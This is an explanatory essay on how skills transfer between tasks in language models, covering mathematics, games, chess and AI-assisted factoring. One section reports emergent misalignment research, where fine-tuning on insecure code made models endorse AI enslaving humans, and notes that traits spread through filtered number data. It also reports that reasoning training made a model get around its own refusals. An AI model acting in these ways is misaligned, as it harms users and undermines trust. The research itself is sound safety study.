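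OpenAI described that model as much stronger in mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, its leading product at the time. It may have had more mathematical training or been a better model overall. Two mathematicians had also used OpenAI's coding tool for closely related work. The company said its staff and agents had not seen this work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

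The results that followed in October required far less effort per problem. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's announcement does not say how much mathematics the model had practiced on, but the same model produced results on many problems without anyone having to build a new system for each.

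In November, people outside the AI companies did something similar with a public model. The problem was finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. For example, if a company wants to connect three towns by cable and the possible links cost 1, 2 and 3, it should build the first two. Computer scientists had wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in direct proportion to the size of the network. They already had a random method that was fast enough. They also had a non-random method, but it missed the target by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could build, so closing the gap matters far more for theory than for practice.

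Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved this problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that it had been open for decades and that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it. He quotes the paper's statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", by OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention." The three researchers verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

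Nobody built 6.2 Astra to find spanning trees. The mathematics case shows that a system no longer has to give up everything else to specialize in mathematics. It does not show that skill in language is enough to produce skill in mathematics, because a general model of this kind has certainly had mathematical training, probably a great deal of it. AlphaProof's builders had to adapt the problems to the system, while Khanna, Putterman and Song could describe theirs in the notation they already used. General systems now also produce formal proofs. Aaronson reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a central conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation on November 23, and that both proofs came with a version in Lean.

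These proofs are strong evidence against Goertzel's argument if it means that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out. Goertzel could reply that there are millions of examples of theorem proving online, so a new proof still falls within the closed scope. But the scope would then include nearly every kind of intellectual work that people have written about, and leave out work that people have never managed to put into words.

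## Does training a modern model on one task make it better at others?

Benchmark scores cannot show whether a general model's skill at one task helps it with another. To test this, researchers can train a model further on one task and then try it on tasks left out of that training. For the further training, they mostly use either reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates written solutions.

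### Changing the rules after training

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on a card game in which it had to make 24 from four cards, using each once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt gave these values. With a jack, a 7, a 6 and an ace, a correct answer is 10 + 7 + 6 + 1 under the training rule and (11 + 7 + 6) × 1 under the test rule.

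In a second task, the model followed a route through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use "left" or "slightly right" instead. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of correct steps along the route under the new rules.

| Task under the new rule | Before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
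| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Route described in words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Route shown in pictures | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 probably means that the model kept naming compass directions regardless of the prompt. Even so, Chu and colleagues needed an initial round of imitation training to make the model's answer format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

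Their title became a slogan, but the poor transfer may be partly due to the training examples. If every training prompt says that a jack counts as 10, a model can ignore that sentence and still do well in training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary imitation carries over much better when the prompts vary and the solutions include the reasoning.

### From mathematics to other subjects

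Handling a new rule in the same card game is near transfer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested farther transfer in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it only on mathematics. One copy was trained to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Another was trained on the same problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right answer.

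| Test | Before | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Truthfulness (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies learned mathematics about equally well, but the one trained by imitation got worse at several other things. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 published models, though those models differed in many other ways.

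They suggest that imitation disturbs the network's internal representations more than reinforcement learning does, but their measurements only partly support this. On mathematics problems, imitation shifted the representations more than twice as far (19.2 against 8.5, on their scale). On the tests that need little reasoning, where imitation did the most harm, the shifts were nearly equal, at 38.2 and 36.9.

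The amount of training greatly affected transfer to other subjects. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model to imitate about 20,000 mathematics solutions. After one pass through the examples, they saw the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. When they continued for eight passes, scores in other subjects typically fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started. Early on, the model wrote very long answers and kept following unproductive paths. Later, its answers became shorter and more accurate.

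Ren and colleagues also varied the examples the model imitated. One set came from Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, if the target is 46 and the numbers are 3, 7 and 25, a solution is 25 + 3 × 7. The solutions in the set included false starts and checks, but no other mathematics.

| Test | Before | Mathematics with full reasoning | Countdown with full reasoning | Mathematics, short solutions of mixed quality |
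|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 14.7 | 66.0 | 41.7 | 14.0 |
| Programming | 37.5 | 55.1 | 43.8 | 20.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 44.1 | 63.3 | 53.0 | 38.4 |
| Following instructions | 64.2 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 52.8 |

The number game Countdown contains no chemistry, so the model evidently learned a way of working from it, such as trying something, noticing that it fails and going back. When Ren and colleagues kept the varied mathematics problems but removed the exploratory reasoning from good solutions, the contest score was 17.0, far below the score after training on Countdown.

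In another comparison, which gave both methods the same problems and number of updates, imitation did better than reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests. This result undermines the slogan, but it does not prove that imitation is superior, because the two methods used different amounts of computing.

Training on one subject helps with some other subjects more than others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled a collection of problems called Guru. They used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on a different subject. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (predicting what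 a piece of code will do) only when trained on the same kind of problem.

The difference was largest on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A 7-billion-weight model trained on the whole Guru collection, which includes such puzzles, scored 39.4. Three models of the same size that other teams had trained on mathematics or science scored between 0.07 and 1.0.

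Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining. The Qwen models were pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training them further on almost any reasoning task could help them use that knowledge. Their pretraining data probably contained far fewer zebra puzzles.

### From games to mathematics

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, on the arcade game Snake. The player steers a snake toward apples without hitting anything else. They then tested the model on geometry, mathematics problems with pictures, and arithmetic about scenes of colored blocks.

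| Training | Mathematics | Block scenes | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| RL on Snake | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| RL on Snake, no reasoning hints | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| RL on Snake, random moves marked correct | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Imitation on Snake | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

About 70% of the average gain of 13.2 points comes from the block scenes, and very little comes from mathematics. The prompts also included mathematical hints, such as an instruction to find the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. Without these hints, the model still improved a lot on block scenes but hardly at all on mathematics.

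Xie and colleagues also trained a model on Snake and a game about rotated objects, then tested it on seven Atari games. Its score rose from 85 to 280 in Space Invaders and from 670 to 1,370 in Ms. Pacman. Its score fell from 9 to 0 in Breakout and did not change in Pong.

Training on more games may help a model with other tasks. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn with text characters. Its accuracy on 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds rose from 56.0% to 63.5%. Training the same way on mathematics raised it to 62.3%, and on programming to 59.0%. But the mathematics and programming models each practiced on only 100 problems, while a game can produce endless new situations. Tests on harder mathematics and real software repair were inconclusive.

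*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger gain in mathematics. After Qwen3-4B-Base learned from a search program's ranked moves, its win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. With the model's "thinking" mode on, mathematics scores were already near their ceiling, so part of what the base model learned from the games may have been to reason at length.

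*SPIRAL* (2025) describes models that played simple games against themselves and carried patterns of reasoning over to mathematics. Training on one game helped most clearly with similar games. For example, a model trained on a simple form of poker won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, which also depends on judging odds. *Stratagem* (2026) criticizes this method for rewarding only winning. A model that wins at tic-tac-toe by remembering to take the center gets the same reward as one that has learned to consider the opponent's replies.

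*ChessArena* (2025) tested transfer from chess by training Qwen3-8B on 56,000 positions, with most of the reward given for choosing a move that Stockfish ranked among the best. It reports gains on contest mathematics and logic puzzles, and on programming when the training mixed chess with other material. This is the kind of far transfer that chess lessons failed to produce in schoolchildren. However, the model had first been trained to imitate about 21,000 written analyses by other language models, most of them much larger, so some of the gain may come from imitating those models rather than from learning chess.

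### New skill, old skill or answer format?

When training on one task raises a model's score on another, the model may have learned a new skill. It may also have become better at using a skill it already had from pretraining, or it may only have learned to format its answers so that the grader accepts them.

In the study by Huan and colleagues, planning scores rose from 10.7 to between 65 and 70 under every training method, including those that damaged other abilities. The base model probably knew many of the answers but did not give them in the required form, since training on mathematics is unlikely to have made it six times as good at planning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that wrapping questions in the standard chat format sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models, which makes any later training look more effective than it was. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning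 Large Language Models* (2026), mentions an experiment in which training a model to imitate just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved its reasoning scores.

The same doubt applies to zebra puzzles. The grader gave partial credit, so even poor guesses should have earned some points. The models trained on mathematics scored near zero, which suggests that they often failed to produce a readable answer. In their single-subject experiments, Cheng and colleagues guarded against this by using the same prompt throughout and training until scores stopped rising, but other teams trained the models that produced the zebra scores.

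The Snake experiment included a control model that was trained with random moves as its answers. It practiced with the same pictures and prompts but barely improved. This is good evidence that the normally trained model improved because it learned to play, not just because it learned to answer prompts.

The same control gives a very different result in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose accuracy on the standard MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 with correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model made nearly three-quarters of the usual gain without being taught any. Two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse.

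Researchers disagree about why random rewards improved the model's scores. One possibility is that a quirk of the training rule strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The gains largely vanished on a newer contest, AIME 2025, which fits this explanation.

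But memorized answers may not be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. When the instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the random tokens, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training contained no mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability.

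Another way to look for new skill is to allow many attempts. Suppose that a test has two problems, and an untrained model solves each in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one in 90% of attempts and the other never. Its average on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 64 attempts, though, the untrained model solves each problem with a probability of

1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96

while the trained one averages only 50%. Training has made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve.

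Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern in their smaller model on contest mathematics, where the untrained version caught up at 64 attempts, but their larger trained model kept its lead over its untrained version. On zebra puzzles, both trained models solved more than their untrained versions could, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign of new skill. The results depend on how randomly the model picks its words. A model may also fail all 64 attempts because it never writes its answer in the right form, and the method cannot rule this out.

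The most convincing tests control what the model knows from the start. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who first taught a model individual functions but withheld all combinations of them. If one function reversed a word and another doubled its letters, the model would never have seen a word both doubled and reversed. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to combine functions, and this skill carried over to new settings.

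*Select and Improve* (2026) could not reproduce this with arithmetic problems. Its model had each skill, but reinforcement learning brought no improvement unless earlier training had included a few simple combinations of those skills. By contrast, in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) report that training on Countdown puzzles carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to arrangements of the arithmetic that the model had not practiced.

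Based on these experiments, when training on an unrelated task improves a model's mathematics, the most likely explanation is that the model is making better use of skill it already had. The best evidence that training can teach a model a new skill involves combining operations it already knows.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated tasks in unexpected and harmful ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans and that a user tired of their husband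 should consider hiring a killer. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none before the fine-tuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They did not see it after training on secure code, or on examples in which the user asked for insecure code, say for a lesson. Those examples contained the same flawed code, so the model apparently learned from the intention behind the answers. The effect was stronger when the questions resembled the training examples, for instance when the model had to reply in the form of code.

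The cause seems to lie in features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that represent something, such as a mocking tone. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the effect by training on wrong advice about subjects from health to car maintenance, and linked it to features that represent kinds of character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared several models and found the same categories of features in all of them. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal and empathy. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with good or bad behavior, so these shifts are only part of what the training did.

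Shared features would explain why the damage spreads. Strengthening the features for a careless or malicious character makes the model more likely to write insecure code, but those features also affect its medical advice. The model could in principle learn to be malicious only when programming, but all the examples involve programming, so nothing in them teaches that restriction. For much the same reason, a network that practices only giveaway checkers forgets the value of a piece in ordinary checkers.

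The link between the training task and the new behavior can be even harder to see. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a GPT-4.1 model on insecure code and had it write lists of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining lists could still make it misaligned.

Even training on ordinary mathematics can have this kind of side effect. After Ren and colleagues trained their model on long mathematical reasoning, it complied with harmful requests more often. It justified complying with excuses such as "for educational purposes", which appeared in 67.3% of its responses, up from 6.3% before the training. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to persist until it got around an obstacle, and that it treated its own refusal as an obstacle.

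These cases show that a model's tasks are not stored separately, at least for character and working habits, but they do not show that knowledge is shared in the same way. For example, training a model on bad code can make it malicious without teaching it any medicine.

### When transfer happens

Training on one task seems to improve others only when the starting model is already capable. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on the same mathematics solutions. The largest, with 14 billion weights, improved in many subjects, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion, gained almost nothing even in mathematics and wrote longer answers. Size alone is not enough, because InternLM2.5-20B is larger but reasons less well, and training it on Countdown raised its score in contest mathematics only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Emergent misalignment is also nearly absent in weaker models.

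The new task must also mainly use operations the model already knows. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained a model to arrange numbers in a search tree, a structure that makes them quick to find. This helped only slightly when the model had to build a similar tree for points in two dimensions, which requires an extra operation. Training directly on the harder task helped far more.

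*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) trained models on one subject at a time and found that some subjects improved performance in other subjects much more than others did. The benefit can also run mainly in one direction. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests, with a second network scoring the quality of answers, improved performance in mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Rewarding verifiably correct answers did much less for open-ended writing.

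The results also depend on how often the training examples are repeated and how hard they are. With the same number of updates, Ren and colleagues got better results from 2,500 solutions repeated eight times than from 20,000 seen once (59.9% against 46.8% in science). Cheng and colleagues found that training on harder mathematics problems raised a contest score from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered the score on an easy programming test from 82.3 to 73.1.

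Nearly all these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. If more capable models transfer more of what they learn to other tasks, the results may understate transfer in the leading models. But those models have already had extensive training in reasoning, so they may have less unused skill for training on a number game to bring out.

Developers can also train a model on many tasks at once instead of relying on transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained one model on all six of their subjects, it did about as well in each as a model trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. They saw little sign that the subjects interfered with one another, though they tested only six. A model could therefore gain broad abilities this way even in Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

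## How well do general models play chess, and can they write the chess program themselves?

Language models can play chess because the text they learn from includes game records, puzzles and chess books. By October 2026, the best general models that researchers had rated played like strong club players when they had to choose every move themselves. This is a change from 1998 because the models were not built to play chess, but a free program such as Stockfish still beats them easily.

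Chess ratings on the Elo scale predict results. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's should score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a 200-point lead in Elo rating is expected to score 76% against the opponent, counting a draw as half a win. With a 400-point lead, the expected score is 91%. Because Elo measures only the differences between players, ratings can be compared only among players who have faced the same opponents. The leaderboard of *LLM Chess*, a benchmark for language models, carries a warning that ratings from different pools of players are not comparable.

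### Choosing moves unaided

In 2023, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct became the first general-purpose model to play chess surprisingly well. The model continues a text instead of holding a conversation, and when given the written record of an unfinished game, it continued with sensible moves. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) puts its rating at about 1,800, the level of a good club player, and in March 2026 still listed it as the best general-purpose model at chess.

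In August 2025, eight newer models competed in the Game Arena tournament on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. They received the game as text, had no tools, and got no help checking whether a move was legal. OpenAI's o3 won. The chess news site Chessdom reports that the organizers also ran more than 40 matches for each pair of models, and estimated that o3 played at the level of a person rated 1,686 and Grok, the runner-up, at 1,395.

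These estimates depend heavily on the test. Magnus Carlsen put o3 at about 1,200, while *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* lists a rating of 758 for o3 at its low-effort setting. Such figures are not good evidence that o3 was weaker than the 2023 model.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led one section of a public leaderboard in April 2026 with a score of 1,869 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reported a more informative test in October. Each model played four games against each of eight chess programs of known strength, and the researchers placed the results on the rating scale of Lichess, a free chess site. Some opponents were versions of Stockfish that could examine only a few positions before each move, so the models can be usefully compared with these limited versions on the same scale.

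| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2,838 |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2,597 |
| Median FIDE Master (two titles below grandmaster) | 2,470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2,085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| Stockfish, 10 positions per move | 1,978 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, at a high reasoning setting, therefore played about as well as Stockfish does when limited to 100 positions. Deep Blue looked at 200 million every second. By the formula above, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 18% against a typical FIDE Master. A game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15, while Stockfish is free and runs on a phone.

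A rating from 32 games could easily be 100 points too high or too low, so it is uncertain whether Gemini or Sol is stronger. Newer models have appeared since and may well play better, but they would still be much weaker than Stockfish without these restrictions, which is rated about 3,700, though on a different scale.

### Keeping track of the board

Language models often make illegal moves, which even weak club players rarely do. They make these mistakes partly because many tests present the game as a list of moves or a line of symbols, from which the models have to work out where each piece is.

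*ChessArena* tested some models both with and without a list of the legal moves. The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind. An answer is unreadable if the test program could not extract a move from it.

| Model | List of legal moves | Unreadable | Illegal | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 2.1 | 0.3 | 97.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | No | 16.9 | 8.7 | 74.4 |
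| Qwen3-8B, trained on chess | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on chess | No | 0 | 30.7 | 69.3 |
| o3 | No | 51.1 | 1.6 | 47.3 |

If a model's moves are legal 74.4% of the time and it gets no second chance, it has about a 5% chance (0.744^10) of making ten legal moves in a row. Many games would end before strategy mattered. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that many leading models struggled to finish games or win consistently, even against a weak opponent. In *ChessArena*, which ran more than 800 games with 13 models, none could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to a player that moved at random.

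But a low share of legal moves need not mean poor chess. A model can find the right move but write it down wrongly, which is a different weakness from losing track of the pieces. More than half of o3's answers were unreadable, and only 1.6% were illegal moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) has a similar problem because it counts answers in faulty notation as illegal moves. Faulty notation made up 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers but only 0.07% of GPT-5's when it had a moderate amount of time to reason.

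*ChessBench* (2026), a short report written by Claude, argues that the models' main failure is losing track of the board. It bases this on an experiment in which giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. But anyone can choose a move from such a list without knowing where any piece is, so the 27% that were still not legal must have some other cause.

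### Networks that learn only chess

Some grandmaster-level results that seem to come from general language models come from transformers trained only for chess. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained a transformer on ten million chess games in which Stockfish had scored the moves. It reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 without any search, by estimating how good each move was. This is striking because Deep Blue could hardly have played at all without search. But the network only takes in a chess position and outputs values for the possible moves. It cannot read a question or write an answer, so it is as narrow as Deep Blue.

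Queen, which Bhaskar and colleagues built for their October paper, is harder to classify because it joins a small general language model to a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The chess network processes the position, and new layers pass its internal signals to the language model, which outputs a move and an explanation in English. Queen's rating was 2,697, close to that of a typical grandmaster.

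The combination took a lot of training. The researchers first trained the connecting layers for up to 240,000 steps on questions about positions, such as which pieces stand on a given file or which captures are possible. They then trained the model to imitate about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought it to 1,782. In each of seven more rounds, the model analyzed the positions that its own best moves would lead to, another model combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position, and Queen learned to produce that explanation directly. Stockfish checked the moves along the way.

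Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) emphasizes how much of this strength comes from the chess network. That network alone has a rating of 2,987, while the language model without it lost all 32 of its games. However, Bhaskar and colleagues ran this test before the seven rounds of improvement, so its result should be compared with the rating of 1,782. They also tested a version with the chess network but without the questions about positions, and it lost every game too. The finished chess network contained nearly all the necessary knowledge, but the language model could not use it until a long period of training had connected the two.

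McDermott complained in 1997 that Deep Blue could not talk about the game it had just won. Queen can, though not always sensibly. Its explanations scored 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 for using chess ideas correctly, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker player, scored 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the explanations itself and may have favored its own style.

### Unfamiliar positions and changed rules

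A model that has read millions of games may have memorized good moves in common positions. To make this less likely, Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 positions that appear nowhere else. A program plays each side's first six moves at random, has Stockfish continue at limited strength, and picks positions where there was a single best move and Stockfish missed it. In December 2025, every leading model found that move in fewer than 40% of the puzzles.

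The puzzles are hard for people too. Five players each tried 20 puzzles from a sample slightly harder than the full set. The two best solved 75%, and the other three, with ratings from 1,700 to 2,265, solved between 40 and 50%. Guessing at random among 40 legal moves would succeed about once in 40 tries, so a model that solves even a quarter of the puzzles is not just repeating games it has read.

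Changing the rules is a more direct test. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked language models whether short opening sequences were legal, first in ordinary chess and then with the starting squares of the knights and bishops swapped. Nf3, which moves a knight from g1 to f3, is one of the most common first moves in ordinary chess. After the swap, that knight starts on f1 and cannot reach f3 in one move. GPT-4, then the leading model, was much more accurate on the ordinary openings than on the swapped ones.

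The drop proves that the model's success with ordinary openings depended partly on having seen them, but not that the model only recited. Suppose a model answers such yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time under the usual rules and 60% of the time after the swap. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's advantage over guessing falls from 40 percentage points to 10, and recitation cannot easily account for the remaining 10.

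People also do worse when familiar patterns disappear, as Chase and Simon's chess master did with randomly placed pieces. A grandmaster playing with the knights and bishops swapped would lose the benefit of years of opening study, so a drop in playing strength does not distinguish language models from people. Asking whether a move is legal is a better test, because someone who knows how a knight moves can check Nf3 on the altered board within seconds and should make almost no mistakes given time. GPT-4's failure may not carry over to the models of 2026, because GPT-4 usually answered without much reasoning and the newer models can write out many steps first.

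*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a similar test, using a position with a white pawn on g1, which is impossible because white pawns start on the second rank and move only forward. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position for this reason. DeepSeek Chat, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast all returned a score, ranging from even to completely winning for White. Stockfish also returned a score, putting White about five pawns ahead, so a program can evidently play superb chess without detecting that a position is impossible.

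### Calling an engine or writing one

All these tests forbid using a chess program, which is the easiest way for a general model to play well. If the model can call Stockfish as a tool, the two together play as well as Stockfish, and the model's own skill at chess hardly matters.

The old complaint about narrow systems concerned tasks for which people had not already built a program. In at least one reported case, a general model has done much of the building. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026), a June post on a forum for chess programmers, presents an engine made in about a week, with all of its code written by Anthropic's Claude. Like Stockfish, Sable scores positions with a small neural network. Hogarth gives its strength as about 3,200 on the scale of the main computer-chess rating list. Stockfish 17.1 has 3,653 on a list of the same family, so Sable would score roughly 7% against it. The 3,200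 figure is Hogarth's own, but even if it is a few hundred points too high, Sable plays far better than Claude itself does.

Hogarth did a good deal of the engineering on Sable himself. He designed the approach, generated the data, ran the training and testing on his own hardware, and did some of the debugging, so Sable was not the product of a single request to Claude. Other members of the forum had mixed feelings about it. Ed Schröder, a veteran of the field, wrote that "computer chess is doomed", and another member asked what the point was.

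Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, gave coding agents much less guidance in an experiment that the Lifeboat Foundation republished. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it write, run and correct programs. Acher asked two of them, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to build a chess engine from scratch in a specified language, then estimate its rating by playing it against engines of similar strength. Some of the languages were poorly suited to the task, such as LaTeX, which scientists use to typeset papers, and Brainfuck, which has only eight commands.

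The programming language matters when judging the result, because the Internet contains the complete code of many chess engines and an agent that writes one in C++ may be rearranging what it has read. Acher found no earlier engine that played full games in LaTeX, Brainfuck or Rocq (a language for checking proofs), yet the agents produced playable ones in all three. These engines still followed decades-old designs, but the agents had to work out how to implement them with poorly suited tools, which is a large part of ordinary engineering.

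In another experiment, coding agents had three hours to reproduce AlphaZero's training method for the simple board game Connect Four, and some did so very well.

### The factoring records of September 2026

Factoring large numbers, which took people years to master, involves the same division of labor. RSA encryption, which protects much of the world's online communication, relies on the difficulty of finding two prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such products as a challenge. The largest that anyone had publicly factored was RSA-250, in 2020.

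The fastest known method for such numbers, the general number field sieve, looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. This is easy with 8,051, because 90² − 7² = 8,051, so the factors are 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97. For a number with hundreds of digits, a program has to collect billions of partial results and combine them by solving an enormous system of equations. CADO-NFS, an open-source program, does this, but its demanding parts were written for ordinary processors, not the graphics chips (GPUs) that fill AI data centers.

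Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 260-digit RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. The next day, Hall reported in Scientific American's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had seemingly used no AI, and quoted his remark about "good old paper and pencil". Lu corrected this in a technical account on September 9. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, on the Czech site Root.cz, Cognition's coding agent Devin helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organize the computation. The run took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000. Lu estimated that the most expensive stage now cost a tenth of what it had with earlier public software.

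Stephen Weis of Anthropic then used Claude to factor the 270-digit number RSA-896 on September 19, as he reports in Weis (2026), *RSA-896*. The computation ran on GPUs that were otherwise idle, according to Ivezic (2026), *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eisele (2026), *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Claude adapted the existing software to these GPUs and that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out to an average of nearly 1,100 GPUs at a time. A Japanese summary of Weis's post, technews (2026), *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, adds that Claude also managed the jobs, on as many as 2,048 GPUs.

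Neither record used a new algorithm or threatens the 2,048-bit keys in common use today. The lack of new mathematics makes the cases more useful for the question of adaptation, because moving a proven method to different hardware is the kind of fitting that Hayes-Roth counted among the main costs of every application.

### Does this count as transfer?

The chess program Sable and the GPU version of CADO-NFS, which factors numbers, are both as specialized as Deep Blue. Neither can do the other's task, so there was no transfer if the term means that one narrow program becomes useful for another task.

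Claude helped to write both a chess engine and a factoring program, though not necessarily in the same version, and applied to each the programming skill it had learned from other software. Unlike the programs themselves, it therefore shows transfer, by the definition used for people and networks. If the task is to write a program, the transfer is fairly near, because programs have much in common. But a customer who wants the best move in a chess position does not care whether the model finds it by thinking or by building something, and for that customer, skill at programming has improved performance at chess.

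The skills people used to build a system had always carried over to new projects better than the finished system did. A coding agent has some of these skills in its weights, so they are now part of a finished system that anyone can copy. In the cost formula, the agent lowers a, the cost of adaptation, by doing some of the work that people used to repeat for each new program.

One objection is that the credit belongs to the chess programmers who spent 70 years developing the designs that Claude used. Chollet warned against mistaking the intelligence of engineers for that of their programs. The objection is fair as a point about originality, but it also applies to Hogarth and to nearly every human engineer. It is stronger against the claim that an agent could do the same in a field without such a history.

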